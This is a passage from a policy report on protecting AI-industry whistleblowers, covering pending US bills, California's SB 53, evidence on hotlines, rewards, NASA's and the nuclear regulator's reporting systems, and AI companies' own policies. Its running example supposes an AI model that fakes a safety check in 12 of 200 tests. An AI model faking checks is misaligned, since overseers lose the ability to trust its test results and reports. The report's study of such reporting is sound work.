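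*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill. But the last action listed in Legisletter's *S. 1792* is the bill's referral to that committee on the day it was introduced. To move faster, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text, extended to cover contractors, in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The defense bill could still pass without the amendment.

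The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a broad draft on AI regulation by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan. It includes whistleblower protections but would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If it overrode SB 53, California's researchers could lose their existing protection, and whether they ended up better off would depend on the federal text.

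None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Eleven other or related AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won control of both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Grassley's bill has sponsors from both parties, which should help, but President Trump has so far preferred voluntary commitments to new rules for AI companies.

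Even if one of these proposals passed, employees deciding whether to speak couldn't be sure that courts would compensate them for lost shares, though courts probably would. Ganz and Koch want AI whistleblower laws to cover shares explicitly. They cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer who won back only salary could therefore lose roughly $245,000 to $317,000 for each year out of work.

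Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens whose right to stay depends on their employer. If the company fires them, they may have to leave the country before a court hears their case. Ganz and Koch propose letting these researchers stay temporarily while there is reasonable cause to believe their reports. Ganz and Koch also want laws to protect warnings that are part of someone's job, since a company could otherwise argue that a safety tester who reported a dangerous result was just doing routine work.

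### Trade secrets, national security and false alarms

AI companies' main objection during the SB 53 debate was that whistleblowers could expose trade secrets. The law limits this risk by restricting who may receive a report and by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law. Officials who pass a report on must also consider the danger to trade secrets and national security. An official could still leak a report, but these limits make it hard to argue that telling the attorney general is the same as telling a competitor.

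The researcher may need more protection here. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, but the faked checks may be legal. SB 53 forbids the company from retaliating but does not expressly give the researcher immunity from a trade-secret claim. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure.

National security is a better reason for limiting who can receive a disclosure. A state official may not have clearance to see a warning system's test results, and whistleblower laws don't authorize people to give classified facts to anyone they like. But legislators can protect people who take secret warnings to someone with clearance, as they have in the intelligence agencies' system. SB 53 instead excludes dangers from lawful federal activity, so the researcher's protection is doubtful even if they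 report the problem to a federal official who already knows the secret.

Employers also worry about unfounded reports. The law firm Debevoise, which advises companies, notes in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that US financial regulators have complained of frivolous claims for whistleblower awards. Investigating a false alarm takes time that safety staff could spend on real dangers. Some employees may also report a danger because they expect to be fired and hope the report will make that harder. Ganz and Koch's proposal would add to this worry by presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, as California already does under some of its labor laws.

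To be protected, a report must rest on a reasonable belief, and a company can still fire the person who made it for a good reason if it can prove that reason. An employer would have a strong defense if it had documented a researcher's missed deadlines for months before the report, but not if it began keeping notes the day after. The law firm Debevoise advises clients to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because an otherwise baseless complaint may contain one legitimate concern.

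## Do reporting channels get people to speak?

Laws against retaliation help only if people use the reporting channels those laws cover. Researchers have studied how people report fraud, and the aviation and nuclear industries have decades of experience with reports of danger. There is much less evidence on AI companies' own channels, partly because the companies that publish their policies don't publish how well they work.

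### Thirty famous whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. About a fifth concerned safety violations, and the most common industry was intelligence.

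| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The employer dismissed the whistleblower unfairly | 20–30% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
| The whistleblower's career benefited | 17–30% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| The first report went outside the organization | 50% |
| The last report went outside the organization | At least 83% |

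The ranges reflect cases in which the sources did not settle the question. Four people sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

These numbers describe famous whistleblowers, who may be very unusual. Retaliation can make a case famous, because a dismissal often leads to a lawsuit and then to news coverage. Suppose employers punish only 200 of every 1,000 whistleblowers, and 6% of those 200 become famous, compared with 1% of the other 800. A list of famous cases would then contain 12 people who suffered retaliation and 8 who did not, a retaliation rate of 60% when the true rate is 20%. Such a list could also understate retaliation, because people whose employers frighten them into dropping a complaint are unlikely to become famous.

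The figure for last reports has a similar problem. If a manager fixes a fault as soon as an engineer mentions it, no journalist writes about the engineer. The sample therefore shows where people go when internal reporting fails, but not how often it fails. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they selected successful cases, and suspect that anonymous whistleblowers are missing because stories with a named hero get more attention.

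The biggest gap in this evidence is that Beri and Baker studied only people who spoke. At least 43% of them had feared retaliation and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act, but they reported anyway. To learn what gets people to speak, researchers need to compare people who reported with people who kept quiet, or study what happens when the rules change.

### Do rewards and hotlines work?

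In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became known, the employee lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with very different duties.

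Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The likely reason is the False Claims Act, which lets a person who exposes fraud against the US government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. The government pays for much of American health care, so the law covers many frauds in that industry. But clerks may also notice false bills at a hospital more easily than false accounts at a bank.

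*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses court rulings that changed how much people could expect to collect under the False Claims Act. When expected rewards rose, people filed more lawsuits. The government joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share settled. Those shares should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted frivolous claims.

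Rewards create a lot of work for the agency that offers them. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. According to Beri and Baker, it received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and made awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips, although many awards concern tips from earlier years. An AI office with a similar caseload would need staff who could pick out one serious report about a model from hundreds of complaints about chatbots.

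Companies worry that cash awards will tempt employees to skip internal channels, a concern Debevoise raises about awards from the Justice Department. But at the Securities and Exchange Commission, three-quarters of award winners had first raised the problem inside their organization, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

Internal hotlines also seem useful. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received unusually many reports went on to have fewer lawsuits. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. A busy hotline may mean that employees trust it, but the study can't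 rule out that well-run companies have both busier hotlines and fewer scandals. Many hotline reports are also about matters such as harassment, which have little in common with a dangerous AI model.

Using a hotline can still be risky. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had reported internally first. This is weaker evidence for going straight to the government than it sounds, because most people start internally and would make up most retaliation cases even if both routes were equally dangerous. Employers also can't punish someone for a confidential report they never hear about.

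### When there is no fine to share

Rewards of this kind are a share of a penalty. In the earlier example, an AI model faked a safety check in 12 of 200 tests, and neither the company nor the Army broke a law by continuing to use it. With no penalty to share, a researcher entitled to 30% would receive nothing.

Reporting a violation might not earn a whistleblower much either. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It offers whistleblowers no share of the fine, and even a 30% share would be at most $300,000, or little more than six months' pay for a typical Anthropic engineer. Beri and Baker recognize the problem and recommend larger penalties, or a larger share for AI whistleblowers.

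A government could instead pay for the information itself, as software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws. That works because the company can reproduce a flaw before paying for it. A government office could likewise rerun the 200 tests and confirm that the model fakes its checks, but it could not confirm that the model would have started a war. If the Army fixed the model and no war followed, nobody would know whether the researcher had prevented a catastrophe or raised a false alarm. Rewarding people for demonstrating faults therefore seems feasible, but rewarding them for predictions would mostly encourage them to exaggerate.

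### Pilots, nuclear inspectors and defense contractors

People will report dangers in large numbers without a cash reward, as they do in aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and nearly hit the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

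The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by asking pilots to report such incidents, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, pilots have sent their reports to NASA instead, which has no power to punish them. Under its Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA staff can call the pilot with questions before they remove the name and other identifying details. They add the report to a public database and warn the industry about urgent hazards. The FAA promises not to use the reports against pilots, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. It also waives the fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days.

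NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. No experiment has measured how many accidents the program has prevented. The history suggests that who receives a report matters a great deal, since pilots were asked for much the same information before and after NASA took over, though the waiver is also a strong incentive to report.

This system would be harder to copy at an AI company. Pilots were afraid of the regulator, which could promise not to punish them. AI staff are more afraid of their employers and colleagues, who have made no such promise. Removing names also protects pilots better, because thousands of them use the same airports. Perhaps a dozen people know about the 12 faked checks, so a report detailed enough to be useful would leave the company with a dozen suspects.

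The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for cases where managers know about a danger but an expert thinks they have misjudged it. An employee can file a "differing professional opinion", and a panel examines the technical argument. One panel member comes from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager decides the case after reading the panel's report, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official.

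Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could survive an earthquake on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in 2014. By then the Associated Press had obtained his filing and reported on it.

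Peck got a reasoned answer from people who understood the subject, and he still worked for the commission when the story appeared. The panel did not side with him, but it may have been right. An AI company could set up such a panel now, but its panel would face commercial pressure that the commission's did not, because agreeing with a worried employee might mean delaying a product and losing sales.

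Defense contractors' employees can take complaints of retaliation to the Pentagon's inspector general, but the office dismisses most of these complaints without a full investigation and upholds only a small minority. It is hard to tell from this how often contractors get away with retaliation. Suppose 100 employees complain, and the office investigates 20 of the complaints and upholds 4. It has then upheld 4% of all complaints and 20% of those it investigated, but neither figure shows how many of the other 96 employees were telling the truth. Some will have had weak cases, and others will have lacked documents that only the employer holds.

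An engineer deciding whether to report a fault is likely to notice the 4%. Delays make the channel even less attractive. GAO found in 2015 that the inspector general's investigations of retaliation against service members had taken an average of 526 days in the previous fiscal year, almost three times the target of 180.

### What AI companies offer their staff

In January 2026, AIWI judged OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to be the most comprehensive policy of its kind published by a frontier AI company. Staff can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line" and stay anonymous while exchanging messages with the company. They may also go to government authorities, including Congress, without telling OpenAI first.

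OpenAI handles misconduct reports and AI safety concerns differently. If an employee reports fraud, the company aims to reply within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally provides an update within 30 days. If the employee reports a dangerous model, compliance staff consult experts to find out whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, but staff can then pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee.

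If the researcher reports the 12 faked checks and the executives knew about them when they released the model, the compliance staff could close the case because the right people had made an informed decision. Nobody would have to judge whether the decision was safe, whereas a nuclear panel would. OpenAI can reasonably reply that compliance officers are not qualified to overrule its researchers, and that people disagree about safety in good faith. But employees who think their leaders are taking too much risk need someone outside that leadership to look at the evidence.

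OpenAI also counts leaks to the media and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct that staff should report. This is unsurprising for a company with secrets to protect, but it means that the same compliance team receives reports about dangerous models and about employees who discuss those models with journalists.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI still saw no way to appeal, no clear guarantee that the compliance team was independent of executives, and no data on how reports turned out. Employees could not tell whether they could enforce the promise of protection in court.

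Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI explains that anonymous reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic has promised internal and external reviews of how well it complies with the reporting policy. If it published the results, outsiders could finally compare a frontier company's promises with what happened to the people who relied on them.

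Companies' written promises to protect whistleblowers can be misleading. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks partly on whether they encouraged staff to speak up. Elon Musk's company xAI scored 75% for committing to protect whistleblowers, while OpenAI, whose framework said less about retaliation, scored 25%. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts who looked at companies' records as well as their documents gave xAI an F for governance and accountability and OpenAI a C. These grades also cover matters such as company structure, but xAI accounts for 5 of the 16 anonymous disclosures that AIWI collected, which also suggests that its record is worse than its written promises.

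The same experts thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes how Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company. An employee wondering whether it is safe to speak at Meta will probably learn more from her case than from the policy.

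Companies' descriptions of their own policies need checking too. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked several companies whether they protected staff who went to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups. OpenAI answered "Full", but noted that its policy specifically protected disclosures to government agencies. xAI said its policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations, so it might not cover faked checks that were dangerous but legal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies also covered credible safety concerns even when no rule had been broken.

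Some staff know little about their company's reporting procedures. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one insider felt uncomfortable even asking about them, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using them. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not say how many people feel this way. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies it rated zero for both training and independent certification of their reporting systems.

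AIWI's collection of cases suggests that employees try internal channels. All six people or groups it names raised their concerns internally before going public, and each case led to some change at the company. Jack Poulson, for example, resigned from Google after spending about a month asking questions internally about a censored search engine for China. Three of the six went on to found organizations that work on AI accountability, but Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, still could not find work after winning two legal cases and receiving about £10,000. Like Beri and Baker's cases, these are unrepresentative.

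In one of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases, insiders reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could search staff messages, emails and documents. The team compared news stories based on leaks with these records to work out which employees had seen the information. Any company with valuable secrets has a legitimate reason to look for leaks. But as AIWI warns, an employee who speaks anonymously today can't count on staying anonymous, and AI makes this kind of search much easier.

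### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

An outside evaluator can interview employees, so that they don't have to come forward themselves. This may help because someone who answers a question in a scheduled interview is less conspicuous than someone who files a complaint, and can't assume that a colleague will answer instead. But the evaluator has to ask about the right things. The reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose would not assess whether a company's safety framework is good enough, so they could miss the faked checks if the framework did not mention them.

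Evaluators also need to be free to report what they find. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies zero on this point, because none had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since added sections to its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on how it selects external reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews should contain.

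Companies have some reason to limit outside reviewers' access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. These precautions protect the company's secrets, but a log of whom the reviewer met could also expose an employee who talked.

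Six companies agreed to more outside scrutiny on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The signers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Their commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

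Under the accord, the companies now have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and they have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

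It is too early to say whether any of this will get employees to talk. Most of the signers already had safety teams, and the three people OpenAI fired in October worked on one. Auditors may make more difference, but research on fraud suggests keeping expectations modest. Financial auditors have legal duties and extensive access to company accounts, yet they uncovered only 10% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, fewer than employees did. AI auditors will depend even more on staff because they have fewer established standards for where to look. Employees are more likely to help if they can meet an auditor without a manager present, if the law protects what they say there, and if the auditor can take a serious finding to someone other than the client.

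### Which barriers can each remedy remove?

People may stay silent because they fear punishment, expect that speaking up would change nothing, or are bound by a contract or secrecy law. A remedy for one of these barriers may not help with the others.

| Remedy | Fear | Futility | Contract | Secrecy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash rewards | Offset lost income, if there is a penalty to share | Little effect | Little effect without legal immunity | No effect |
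| Anonymous company hotline | Helps if many people know the fact | Helps only if managers act | Rarely an obstacle inside the company | Usable only if the recipients have clearance |
| Confidential system like NASA's | Strong if whoever could punish the reporter agrees not to | Helps, because others can learn from the reports | Needs a law or the company's consent | Needs a separate classified version |
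| Review panel like the nuclear regulator's | Weak, because managers know who objected | Strong, because the employee gets a reasoned answer | Rarely an obstacle inside the organization | Works if the panel has clearance |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Some help, because they can ask everyone | Strong if they can publish or delay a release | The company can give permission | Works only if they have clearance |
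| Inspector general | Weak, given the delays and low success rate | Uncertain | The law overrides the contract | Can receive classified facts |

A company that wanted to hear more from its staff could combine several of these measures. An anonymous hotline lets people complain safely, but managers may ignore them if there is no review panel. Few people dare to question a panel without anonymity, even if it gives good answers.

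None of these remedies lets a person with a clearance tell the public a classified fact. Reporting channels also do little about loyalty. An engineer who keeps quiet so that colleagues don't lose a contract has the same reason not to report anonymously, because an anonymous report could also lead to the loss of the contract.

People who don't see a danger won't report it through any channel. The NASA engineers who came to accept damaged seals would not have called a hotline about them. An outside evaluator might have helped by asking for every unexpected test result, including those that worried no one.

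Reporting channels also can't settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has said publicly that his company lacks a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and its chief executive has warned about similar dangers. Employees who raised this concern through a better hotline would only be telling Anthropic's leaders something they already know.
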